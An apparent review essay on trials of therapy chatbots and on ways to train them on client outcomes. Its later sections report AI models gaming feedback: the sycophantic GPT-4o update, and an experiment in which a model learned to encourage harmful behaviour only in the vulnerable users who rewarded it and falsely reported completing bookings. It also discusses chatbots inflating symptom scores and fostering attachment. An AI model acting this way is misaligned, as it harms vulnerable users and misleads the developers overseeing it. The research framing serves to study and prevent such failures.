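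*Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that depression scores on the PHQ-9 had fallen by 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 on the waiting list after four weeks, and by 7.93 and 4.22 after eight weeks. Therabot's advantage was therefore about 3.5 points, and it lasted for at least a month after the four weeks ended. If improvement varied as much as in James and colleagues' English service, this advantage is between 0.6 and 0.7 standard deviations, roughly what trials of human therapy find.

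Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports average reductions of 51% in depressive symptoms, 31% in anxiety and 19% in concerns related to eating disorders. These figures compare Therabot users' symptoms before and after treatment. Depression scores in the waiting-list group fell about half as far as in the Therabot group, so only about half of the 51% reduction can be due to the chatbot.

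Comparison with a waiting list also can't show which part of the experience helped. Therabot's users received daily prompts, wrote about their feelings and had reason to expect a new treatment to work. People on the waiting list had none of this, and some may have put off seeking other help because they knew their turn was coming. Another chatbot, or a daily diary, might have done as well. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* calls for larger trials that compare chatbots with an active alternative. It also points out that Therabot's eating-disorder group was at risk but did not have an established disorder, so the trial provides little evidence about treating one.

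The waiting list is still a fair comparison for people who would otherwise get no treatment. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), Jacobson says that the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. For people who would otherwise go untreated, it matters more that Therabot beat waiting than why it did, but a developer deciding what to train on needs to know the reason.

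Participants rated their alliance with Therabot about as highly as clients usually rate their alliance with human therapists. Baldwin and colleagues found that therapists with higher average alliance ratings had better outcomes, so Therabot's ratings are encouraging if people mean the same thing when they rate a machine. But a user who agrees that Therabot "understands" them might mean only that its replies make sense, while a client of a human therapist might mean more than that.

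### When the comparison group gets something too

Gallagher also reports a trial in which a chatbot made no difference to anxiety or depression. Norell and colleagues recruited 400 Americans from racial and ethnic minority groups who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. They randomly assigned half to a chatbot called Rosie and half to a monthly children's book club. A year later, the Rosie group scored 0.23 points lower than the book club group on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire (95% confidence interval from 1.05 lower to 0.59 higher), and 0.10 points higher on the GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire.

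The Rosie trial is weak evidence against therapy chatbots, because most participants had little depression to treat. At least half began with a PHQ-9 score of 3 or less, so they could not have improved by 3.5 points, the difference between the Therabot group and its waiting list. Rosie also isn't a therapist. *Rosie, a Health Education Question-and-Answer Chatbot for New Mothers*, an earlier pilot study, describes an app that answers questions about pregnancy, parenting and child development. Such answers may be useful without reducing depression.

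The newest meta-analysis of generative chatbots, summarised in Yesil (2026), *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*, covers 20 randomised trials, and its result falls between these two. The chatbots reduced depression by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about 1.2 points on the PHQ-9 if improvement varied as much as it did in the English service. James and colleagues found a gap of the same size between an average therapist and one a standard deviation better. A more cautious calculation could not rule out zero benefit for depression. The average benefit for anxiety was 0.14 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Only two of the 20 trials had a low risk of bias, and few followed people for more than three months.

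Three other reviews drew their boundaries differently. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* covers CBT chatbots, and *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* covers AI chatbots for depression more generally. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* covers university students, and separates trials by what the comparison group received. In this table, a positive number means the chatbot did better:

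| Chatbots and comparison | Number pooled | Benefit for depression (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Generative chatbots | 20 trials in the review | 0.21 (0.02 to 0.41) |
| CBT chatbots | 10 studies | 0.40 (0.17 to 0.62) |
| AI chatbots for depression | 11 trials | 0.46 (−0.10 to 1.02) |
| Students, compared with little or no help | 3 comparisons | 0.41 (0.27 to 0.56) |
| Students, compared with another conversation program | 2 comparisons | −0.17 (−0.91 to 0.58) |

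The student figures fit the idea that much of the benefit comes from having something to talk to, but two comparisons aren't enough to establish it, and the interval in the last row includes both a large benefit and a large disadvantage. The reviews' results for anxiety also differ. Chatbots reduced it by 0.44 standard deviations among students who were compared with people getting little or no help, while the CBT chatbots had almost no effect (0.03).

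Averages like these are a poor guide to any particular product. The review of 11 trials estimated that the true effect in a new setting could range from a benefit of 1.50 standard deviations to a disadvantage of 0.58.

The most favourable evidence comes from a trial that compared AI with face-to-face therapy. ReachMD reports that researchers randomly assigned 995 distressed university students to 12 weeks of a conversational AI platform, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. The AI group had lower anxiety scores at 12 weeks than the therapy group. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* describes what may be the same trial, with the same three options. Among participants who started in the clinical range for anxiety, 56.5% of AI users no longer met the threshold after treatment, compared with 10.4% of those in group therapy. For depression, the figures were 46.5%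 and 26.4%.

Beating a treatment led by people is much more impressive than beating a waiting list. But members of a group share their therapist's attention, and 10.4% is so low that this group therapy may have been a poor treatment for anxiety. The result would be more convincing if another team repeated it against individual therapy, or against a group treatment with a good record.

### High ratings and uncertain benefit

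Judging a chatbot's words takes much less time than following its users for months. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Arthur Herbener and colleagues that used the Cognitive Therapy Scale, the 11-skill scale that Huang and colleagues turned into a reward. Sixty-five university students with mild to moderate distress each had one 30-minute session with a CBT chatbot. Trained graduate students scored the transcripts out of 66, where 40 is the usual threshold for competence.

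The chatbot scored at least 40 in 30 of the 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1, compared with 40.3 for human therapists in 18 earlier studies. The preprint, *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, shows how much this comparison depends on which human studies are used. The chatbot scored 0.30 standard deviations below therapists overall, but only 0.08 below those in the six best studies, which is not a reliable difference. It scored 0.52 above therapists in the five studies of medium quality. The raters also knew they were scoring a machine, and they rated text using a scale designed for recordings.

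The chatbot did better than the human therapists on general skills such as expressing empathy, but worse on specific CBT techniques. It had trouble identifying clients' key beliefs, helping them reach their own conclusions and adapting its methods to the person. Herbener warns that visible skill isn't the same as clinical effectiveness, and the studies of human therapists' competence scores suggest the same.

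Readers often prefer language models' replies to therapists' when they judge only the text. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, showed 150 users and 23 licensed therapists answers to real patients' questions. Both groups rated the models' answers as clearer, more respectful and more supportive than therapists' answers, but said they would rather have support from a human therapist. The models' answers were longer and more positive in tone, which may partly explain the ratings.

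PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* describes an experiment in which people read excerpts without knowing who had written them. They rated the AI's excerpts as more empathetic, professional and accurate, but lost this preference once they learned that a machine had written them. The experiment used only three human and three AI transcripts, so it is weak evidence about therapists in general. It does show that people can judge the same words differently depending on who they think wrote them.

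Human therapists do better than AI in some of these comparisons. In the American Psychiatric Association's *New Research Human vs ChatGPT Therapists*, 29% of raters called the human therapist's text-based CBT highly effective, while fewer than 10% said the same of the AI's. The human was also better at setting an agenda and helping clients reach their own conclusions, but the two were similar at understanding the client's point of view. Herbener and colleagues found much the same pattern.

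All these studies measure people's impressions of the words. A better test of advice is whether people act on it and feel better later. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, ran such a test, described in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 2,302 people representative of the British public. Most had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about their hobbies.

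Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the model's advice, including 62% of those with the most serious problems. But their well-being was no better than that of people who had chatted about hobbies. It had been lower for a time, perhaps because spending twenty minutes discussing a personal problem is less cheerful than discussing a hobby.

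Participants had only one conversation and were not seeking treatment, so a course of therapy could still have a lasting effect. If friendly conversation with an AI improves well-being whatever the subject, the control group would have benefited too, and the trial would not have shown that benefit. Even so, the result means that developers can't assume advice is good because many users follow it.

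People may also come back to a chatbot that isn't helping them. Hale and Summerfield (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, report trials with 3,534 people in which they adjusted a model's internal activity to vary how strongly it sought a closer relationship with the user. Over four weeks, users enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less, but showed more signs of attachment and more intention to seek AI companionship in future. Their psychological and social health did not noticeably improve. Slingshot's reward for its chatbot Ash includes whether users return, and these trials are a good reason to give that signal little weight.

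Familiarity may also raise ratings. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask a language model for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Some used a version that had information about them from a survey or from earlier conversations, and others used one that didn't. How competent, useful and close the model seemed depended more on repeated use than on whether it had this information. A chatbot that people have used for a month may therefore get better ratings than one they have just started using, even if it doesn't help them more.

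Flattery could widen the gap between how highly users rate a chatbot and how much it helps them. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments in which overly agreeable AI advice made people less willing to act considerately in a conflict. Stanford (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Cheng, who worries that such advice lets people avoid the friction that healthy relationships need. A man who complains about his wife may rate a chatbot highly for agreeing with him, and then get along worse with her.

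### How the trials looked for harm

An average improvement can hide people who got worse, so a trial should count them. Many of the chatbot trials do this poorly, and Yesil describes safety reporting across the 20 trials as minimal.

Luettgau and colleagues took more care than most researchers to protect participants from harmful replies. Licensed clinicians, career coaches and counsellors rated sample replies for harm, and the researchers trained a small model on those ratings to check everything GPT-4o wrote. If the model flagged a reply, GPT-4o had to write another before the participant saw anything. The researchers later read the flagged replies and judged that 0.09% of all replies were potentially harmful. Without the check, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply. Telling GPT-4o to follow safety guidelines did not reduce the rate of such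 replies.

This is reassuring about single replies, but the researchers reviewed only what the checker had flagged, so the 0.09% leaves out anything harmful that it missed. Such a filter also can't easily catch harm that builds up gradually, such as when a chatbot reassures an anxious person forty times in a week. To detect that, researchers have to track people's symptoms and count how many get reliably worse, which Luettgau and colleagues included in their aims.

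Among participants in the Rosie trial who were pregnant when they joined, Rosie's users reported 40% more pregnancy complications than the book club did (95% confidence interval 2% to 92%). Norell and colleagues suggest that Rosie may have made people more aware of symptoms, or that the difference was due to chance, which is plausible because they tested many outcomes. People who used Rosie more also scored 1.63 points higher on the GAD-7, an anxiety scale, but that may be only because worried parents ask more questions.

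Most of what we know about safety comes from people at fairly low risk. Herbener and colleagues excluded students with severe distress or a diagnosed disorder. In Rosie's pilot, a clinical social worker contacted anyone who seemed to be facing an emergency, within 24 hours. These precautions were sensible, but they mean we can't learn from these results how the chatbots would do alone with someone in danger. Therabot's developers caution that generative AI can become dangerous in a mental health crisis if no clinician is overseeing it.

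### The missing comparison of training methods

No published trial seems to have compared symptoms between people who used differently trained versions of the same model, though a small or recent one could easily have been missed.

In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 147 adults to a therapy chatbot called ChatMind, to ordinary ChatGPT or to no treatment. ChatMind follows solution-focused therapy, in which the client looks for small steps towards what they want instead of analysing the problem. The researchers asked both chatbot groups to have nine conversations over three weeks, and told the ChatGPT group to talk to the chatbot as though it were a therapist.

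Compared with no treatment, ChatMind reduced depression scores on the PHQ-9 by 0.47 standard deviations and ChatGPT reduced them by 0.44. Neither had a significant effect on anxiety, well-being or a second depression questionnaire, so the benefit for depression is uncertain. The two chatbots did not differ significantly on any measure, but with 44 people in one group and 60 in the other, the true difference could be about 0.4 standard deviations in either direction.

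If the result holds up in a larger trial, it would suggest that specialised design adds little to a good general model. It would still be weak evidence about training, because ChatMind's makers shaped it with written instructions and extra software, and there is no sign that they trained its model on therapy sessions. The two apps also differed in structure, and 39% of the ChatMind group completed every session, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group.

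*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* reports a two-week trial in which 160 people used either the rule-based chatbot Woebot or a version with generative AI added. The trial was double-blind, so the two groups should have had similar expectations, but it tested whether to use generative AI at all, not how to train it. Luettgau and colleagues gave the same model different instructions and different amounts of personal information, without changing its training. People whose version had personal information about them followed its advice slightly more often and later reported higher well-being than those whose version didn't.

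*PromptSense* (2026) compared further training with better instructions for a mental health chatbot. Better instructions made its replies considerably more empathetic and improved their overall quality, while further training brought only marginal gains. But the researchers measured the quality of replies, not whether users recovered, and mental health professionals had not yet evaluated the results.

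Developers can't tell from the existing trials whether a chatbot's effect came from imitating good therapy, from its instructions or from the base model's existing abilities. Therabot's users, too, might have improved as much with the same base models and a page of careful instructions.

Researchers have already run this sort of comparison in political persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues that varied the model's size, later training and instructions, and measured how far people changed their views. All three made more difference than tailoring the arguments to the individual. Such a study is easier in politics, because researchers can ask about an opinion as soon as the conversation ends.

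## Ways to train on client outcomes, and how each can fail

A client's recovery takes weeks to measure, but developers can still train on it. There are four main ways to do this:

| Method | Data it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the treatments that went well | Transcripts with each client's scores | Luck and easy clients look like skill |
| Reward the model for clients' later reports | The model's own conversations, with scores from weeks later | The scores are noisy, and the model may influence them |
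| Randomly assign users to different versions and keep the better one | Each user's version and scores | It is slow and doesn't show which remarks helped |
| Track each user and change course when progress stalls | Regular scores from every user | Many warnings are false alarms |

### Copying treatments that went well

The simplest approach is to discard the transcripts of clients who didn't recover and imitate the rest. This favours clients who were only mildly ill, because they had the least distance to cover. It is fairer to compare each client's improvement with the usual improvement for people who started at the same point, as Brown and colleagues did when they ranked therapists. The difference then determines how much each transcript counts:

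training score = sum over clients of (weight × log P(everything the therapist said))

weight = e^((actual improvement − expected improvement) ÷ α)

If α is 4 points on the PHQ-9, a client who improved 4 points more than expected gets a weight of 2.7, and one who improved 2 points less than expected gets 0.6. Training amounts to ordinary imitation when α is very large, because the weights are almost equal, but a very small α makes the model copy only a handful of the most successful treatments.

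The method comes from research on simulated robots and games. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019) describes it as two ordinary prediction problems, estimating the expected result and then imitating with weights. *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting* (Hong, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) gave each complete episode a single weight, based on how far its result exceeded the result predicted from its starting point. This worked well on records that mixed many poor episodes with a few good ones.

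Therapy is much less predictable than most of those tasks, so many of the best results are due to luck. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows why this matters with a small gambling game. A player can take a certain prize of 1 point or make a bet that wins 1 point half the time but loses 2.5 points on average. If a model copies only the rounds that earned 1 point, the bet wins in every example that includes it. The model then bets in a third of its own rounds and loses an average of 0.17 points per round, however many rounds it learned from.

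A similar calculation for therapy shows only a small gain. Suppose a developer keeps only the tenth of treatments with the best results relative to the client's starting point. Those clients did about 1.75 standard deviations better than expected. But if therapists explain 5% of the variance in outcomes, the therapists who treated them are only about 0.09 standard deviations better than average. Choosing the top tenth of therapists, based on records of 27 clients each, gains about 0.3 standard deviations. Some therapists may also have worked unusually well in the selected treatments, which would add an unknown amount to the 0.09.

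Paster and colleagues solve the problem in their game by grouping rounds in which the player behaved alike and using each group's average result. A therapy developer could similarly weight transcripts by the therapist's average outcome instead of each client's own outcome.

Strong weighting also wastes data. *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that weights make training noisier and less accurate on average. If improvement follows a bell curve and α is one standard deviation, 1,000 weighted transcripts carry about as much information as 370 equally weighted ones. If α is half a standard deviation, they carry about as much information as 18 equally weighted transcripts.

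More data would reduce the noise but not the errors caused by differences between clients. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) explains that if something unrecorded affects both what a person does and the result, past records do not show the effect of the action. *Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning with Biased Offline Data and Imperfect Simulators* (2024) gives an example in which this bias remains even with unlimited data.

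In therapy, this could be dangerous. Suppose therapists ask about suicide mainly when a client seems hopeless in a way the questionnaire misses. Those clients will probably recover less than their starting scores predict, so their transcripts get low weights. The model then learns to ask about suicide less often, even if asking saves lives.

Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020), in *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*, found a partial solution at Crisis Text Line, where volunteers counsel people in distress by text message. Counsellors choose their shifts, but within a shift the service assigns conversations to them at random, so the researchers compared counsellors only with others on similar shifts.

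They also measured each counsellor's habits in one set of conversations and results in another. Otherwise, a habit might seem helpful only because satisfied people prompt it. For example, counsellors say "you're welcome" after someone thanks them, but saying it more often would not help clients. Analyses without these precautions often overestimated how much a habit mattered.

A therapy platform could use the same precautions before choosing whose transcripts to copy. But Zhang and colleagues studied which counsellors should take more conversations, and they consider it harder to work out which habits to teach. A cheerful counsellor may get good results for reasons other than cheerfulness, in which case copying the cheerfulness wouldn't give a model the same results.

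### What immediate approval teaches a model

A developer who doesn't want to wait for outcomes can ask users to rate each reply. This can go wrong, as it did with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in ChatGPT in late April 2025. The update flattered users, encouraged impulsive actions and fed their anger and doubts. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

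Before the release, the update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it had liked it. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but the company trusted the users' ratings and released it anyway. Those ratings had the same weakness as the reward, so they couldn't reveal the problem.

Training can turn raters' mild preference for flattery into a large increase in flattering replies. In the kind of model that *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses, a number called optimisation pressure determines how strongly training favours high-scoring replies. Suppose 10% of an AI's replies flatter the user before training, and raters prefer flattery to honesty 60% of the time. Each unit of pressure then multiplies the odds of a flattering reply by 1.5, so 46% of replies are flattering after 5 units and about 86% after 10.

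Some users are also more likely than others to reward harmful responses. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. When all the users rewarded encouragement, the model learned within a few rounds of training to encourage the harmful behavior.

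The researchers then made only 2% of users reward encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and encourage them, and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not change after training. When the researchers had such a model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

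Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding conventional safety examples helped little, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in the therapy setting. But in a setting where a booking tool failed, the model trained on the filtered data stopped falsely reporting that it had booked a ticket and instead discouraged users from travelling, which is harder to notice.

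The users in these experiments were language models, some of which the researchers designed to be gullible, so the results don't show how often this would happen with real people. Even so, they show that a developer can't take a model's good treatment of most users as proof that it is safe.

Later experiments with real people found subtler harms. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned people to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI talked to it every other day for three weeks. The flattering AI made dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding. A rating at the end of each chat would not capture this harm, because it appears in other relationships.

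First impressions also fade. In the trials that Hale and Summerfield report, users initially rated relationship-seeking versions of a model 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than more distant versions. By the twentieth conversation, the gap was 4 points. Users never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful. A developer who collected ratings only on the first day would have chosen the relationship-seeking style without seeing its appeal shrink.

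### Asking after the result is known

Users can give more useful ratings if they know how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with a shopping chatbot. They trained one version on ratings that a simulated shopper gave right after the chat, and another on ratings the shopper gave after learning something about the product it had chosen. The version trained on immediate ratings learned to make false claims, such as that a television had the resolution the shopper wanted.

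The researchers then had 200 real people shop with one version or the other. Right after the chat, people rated the two almost equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for the version trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 for the other. Once buyers learned whether the product met their needs, the first version's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers wanted to return the product, was 64% with the first version and 23% with the second.

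This is good evidence that when a rating is given can matter more than who gives it. But a depression score is the client's own report, which a chatbot could influence through conversation in a way it can't influence a television's resolution. The shopping outcomes used in training were also simulated and immediate, while a simulated recovery would mostly reflect what people have written about therapy.

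With real clients, a developer would reward the model for any improvement beyond what the client's starting score predicted. This reward would be very noisy, since even a style that improved outcomes by 0.2 standard deviations would explain only about 1% of the variation in reward. Simulated clients can be reset so that a developer can compare several attempts with the same client, but real clients can't.

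The developer must also divide one result among hundreds of replies. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, discuss several ways to do this. One is to train a second model to predict the final result from an unfinished conversation, and reward each part of the conversation for how much it changes the prediction:

reward for a session = predicted improvement after it − predicted improvement before it

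Suppose the second model predicts an improvement of 5 points at the start, 6 after one session and 4 after the next, and the client eventually improves by 8. The rewards are +1, −2 and +4. They add up to 3, which is how much more the client improved than first predicted. The model being trained gets feedback sooner, but its total reward still depends on the client's actual improvement.

If a developer skips the real questionnaires and uses only the predictions, the therapy model could earn rewards by getting clients to say hopeful things, because people who say hopeful things usually recover more often. When the developer includes the real score, the last reward cancels any credit for hope that didn't lead to recovery. The predictions may still be poor, because transcripts have so far predicted changes in depression only weakly.

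Anderson, Kumar and colleagues also suggest an easier method, which is to score individual replies for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty instead of rushing to reassure them. They recognise that researchers would first have to check these features against outcomes that matter. Until then, rewarding the features is another way of rewarding expert opinion.

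### Randomly assigning users to versions

A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by using outcomes only to compare finished versions of a model. The developer randomly assigns users who agree to take part to one of two versions, then keeps the version whose users improve more. Random assignment makes the two groups of users similar on average, even in ways that nobody measured.

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs roughly this many people:

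users per version = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Detecting a difference of 0.2, about the gap between an average therapist and one a standard deviation better, takes about 390 users per version. Detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 1,570. If the outcome is the final score, adjusting for the starting score can reduce these numbers. In Brown and colleagues' data, starting scores explained 49% of the variance in final scores, so adjusting for them would cut the 390 to about 200.

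No human therapist sees enough clients to run such a comparison alone. A chatbot with 1,000 consenting new users a week could recruit enough people in just over three weeks to detect a difference of 0.1. If treatment lasted eight weeks, the comparison would be finished in under three months.

A trial by Hale and Summerfield shows this is practical. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to use one of five versions of the same model for four weeks, and 89% completed the study. The estimated difference in effect on emotional health between relationship-seeking and more distant versions was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), which rules out a difference as large as 0.1. However, the participants came from the general public, and many had little distress to relieve.

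The versions in such a comparison don't have to differ much. Stanford reports that researchers made a model more critical by telling it to begin its output with "wait a minute". A developer could test whether a similar instruction helps clients before paying for new training.

Repeated comparisons can mislead, however. Suppose a developer tests 20 changes that make no difference. Each has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better, so there is a 40% chance that at least one will. Even a winning change that does help will tend to look better than it is, as the top therapists did in Brown and colleagues' first set of records. The developer should test a winning version again on new users.

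Results also arrive slowly compared with how fast AI models change. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. A finding about one version may not apply after the developer replaces the underlying model. Each comparison also shows only which version did better, so someone still has to think of good changes to try.

Averages can hide serious harm to a small group. If a version made 2% of its users worse by a full standard deviation, as a model that targeted vulnerable people might, the average would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations. Detecting that would take about 39,000 users per version. Counting the people who get reliably worse would take far fewer, about 2,200 per version if the harm raised their share from 5% to 7%.

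### Changing course when a client isn't improving

A developer can also use outcomes during treatment, by warning the chatbot when a user falls behind the usual course of recovery. The chatbot then asks what isn't working, tries another approach or refers the user to a human therapist. In trials, similar warnings to human therapists slightly helped their clients.

Some warning signs appear in the conversation itself. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues recommend watching for repeated requests for reassurance, growing distress, lost sleep and dependence on the AI for ordinary decisions. They suggest that the AI first slow down and name the pattern, then ask whether the user wants a different kind of help, and recommend outside support if the pattern continues. Watching for these signs might catch a gradual problem that can't be seen in any single reply.

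Many warnings would be false alarms. If the chatbot is failing 10 of 100 users, and the software catches 8 of them but also flags 15% of the other 90, it produces about 22 warnings, of which only 8 are correct. Changing a treatment that was about to work could do harm, so the first response to a warning should be to ask the user a question.

Developers can also easily overrate whatever the chatbot does after a warning, because people tend to trigger warnings in unusually bad weeks and most would feel somewhat better the following week anyway. To find out whether a change helps, the developer could randomly assign flagged users who are not in danger either to continue as before or to try something new. Over many users, these experiments would show which changes help people who are stuck, and the developer could use the results to train later versions.

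Therapists are scarce, so a chatbot's referral may put someone on a long waiting list. The chatbot should keep supporting them until a therapist can see them.

### Missing and unreliable answers

All these methods rely on users to report how they feel, and many won't. Zhang and colleagues report that people rated only 29% of conversations at Crisis Text Line. Of those ratings, 87% were positive, but nobody knows how people would have rated the other 71% of conversations.

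Missing answers can make a worse product look better. Suppose two versions work equally well, but one is so irritating that the worst-off fifth of its users leave. The average outcome among its remaining users is then 0.35 standard deviations higher, so the irritating version appears better by more than the difference between a good therapist and an average one.

The developer therefore has to follow up with everyone, including people who stopped using the chatbot. Luettgau and colleagues kept about 95% of their participants for a second survey two to three weeks later, but they recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. A developer might need to pay users to complete the final questionnaire, and should check that users of both versions respond at similar rates.

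The model may also influence how clients answer questionnaires. A chatbot that tells a client how far she has come just before she fills one in might lower her symptom score without changing how she sleeps or works. Training would reinforce such remarks if they led to better scores. The developer could reduce this risk by sending the questionnaire separately, some days after the last conversation, and by having clinicians interview a sample of clients without knowing which version of the chatbot they used. Records of sleep, work or emergency visits would be even harder to improve with such remarks alone.

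The best time to measure depends on how quickly treatment works. A client who has just begun exposure therapy may feel worse for a week or two, so an early measurement would favour a chatbot that only reassures people. With a later measurement, job changes, new medication and dropout have more time to distort the comparison. Measuring at the end of treatment and again several months later would show whether an early advantage lasts.

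Conversations about mental health are also very private, and removing names is not enough to protect people. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy says patients should have a real chance to refuse. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues want developers to collect as little outcome data as possible, and only from people who opt in. This protects users, but those who opt in may differ from those who don't.

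Comparing versions has an advantage here because the developer needs only each person's scores and the version they used, so nobody has to read the conversations or train on them. Copying successful treatments and rewarding individual conversations both require transcripts together with health records, which even the Therabot team has not used for training. Users should still know that they are in an experiment, and the developer should stop it early if one version is clearly doing harm.

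### Judging both the process and the result

A developer can judge the model's replies instead of waiting for client outcomes. This is faster, and it can catch dangerous replies that happened to do no harm. A man might recover because he found a job, even though the chatbot told him to stop his medication. Disasters are also too rare to show up reliably in average outcome scores, and developers shouldn't wait for one before correcting the model.

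Experts' scores for therapy sessions barely predict whether clients improve, which is the argument against relying on such judgments. But experts may be better at recognising unacceptable replies than at ranking acceptable ones. Luettgau and colleagues trained a small model on professionals' ratings of advice. It separated safe replies from harmful ones with 96% accuracy, but chose the correct level on a five-point scale of harm only 70% of the time. Part of the gap arises because choosing between two categories is easier than choosing among five, and because the two-category test left out borderline cases. Still, it makes sense to use expert judgment mainly to rule out unacceptable replies.

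Limits alone are not enough if the developer also trains the model hard on a flawed reward, as Williams and colleagues' booking experiment showed. It is safer to use outcomes to choose between a few versions, because this gives a model much less opportunity to learn how to manipulate its score. A developer could combine the methods like this:

1. Train the model to imitate typed therapy by competent practitioners whose clients do well, with notes explaining their decisions.
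2. Have clinicians write down what the model must never do and what it must always do, such as respond to signs of suicide. Test every new version against these rules, and don't release one that fails.
3. Make a few versions that differ in one important respect, such as how soon they suggest exposure.
4. Randomly assign consenting users to these versions, and measure symptoms, dropout and deterioration at the end of treatment and some months later.
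5. Keep the version that helps most without making more people worse, confirm the result with new users, and try another change.

While the versions are in use, the developer would also monitor each user and refer people who aren't improving.

These comparisons would be slow. With follow-up, a developer might complete three or four a year, and some would find no difference. Training directly on outcomes could in principle improve a model much faster. But the rewards are noisy and the model might learn to influence them, so a developer has good reason to start with comparisons. Once those have shown which measures people report honestly and which gains last, the developer could cautiously try using the same measures as rewards.

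Large AI companies already have most of the necessary tools. OpenAI says it trains its models first on ideal responses and then by reinforcement learning. It then runs automated and expert tests and tries new versions on a small number of users. In April 2025, those user tests measured ratings, preferences and usage. A therapy developer would also need to send users a questionnaire some weeks later and let expert testers stop a release that users like.
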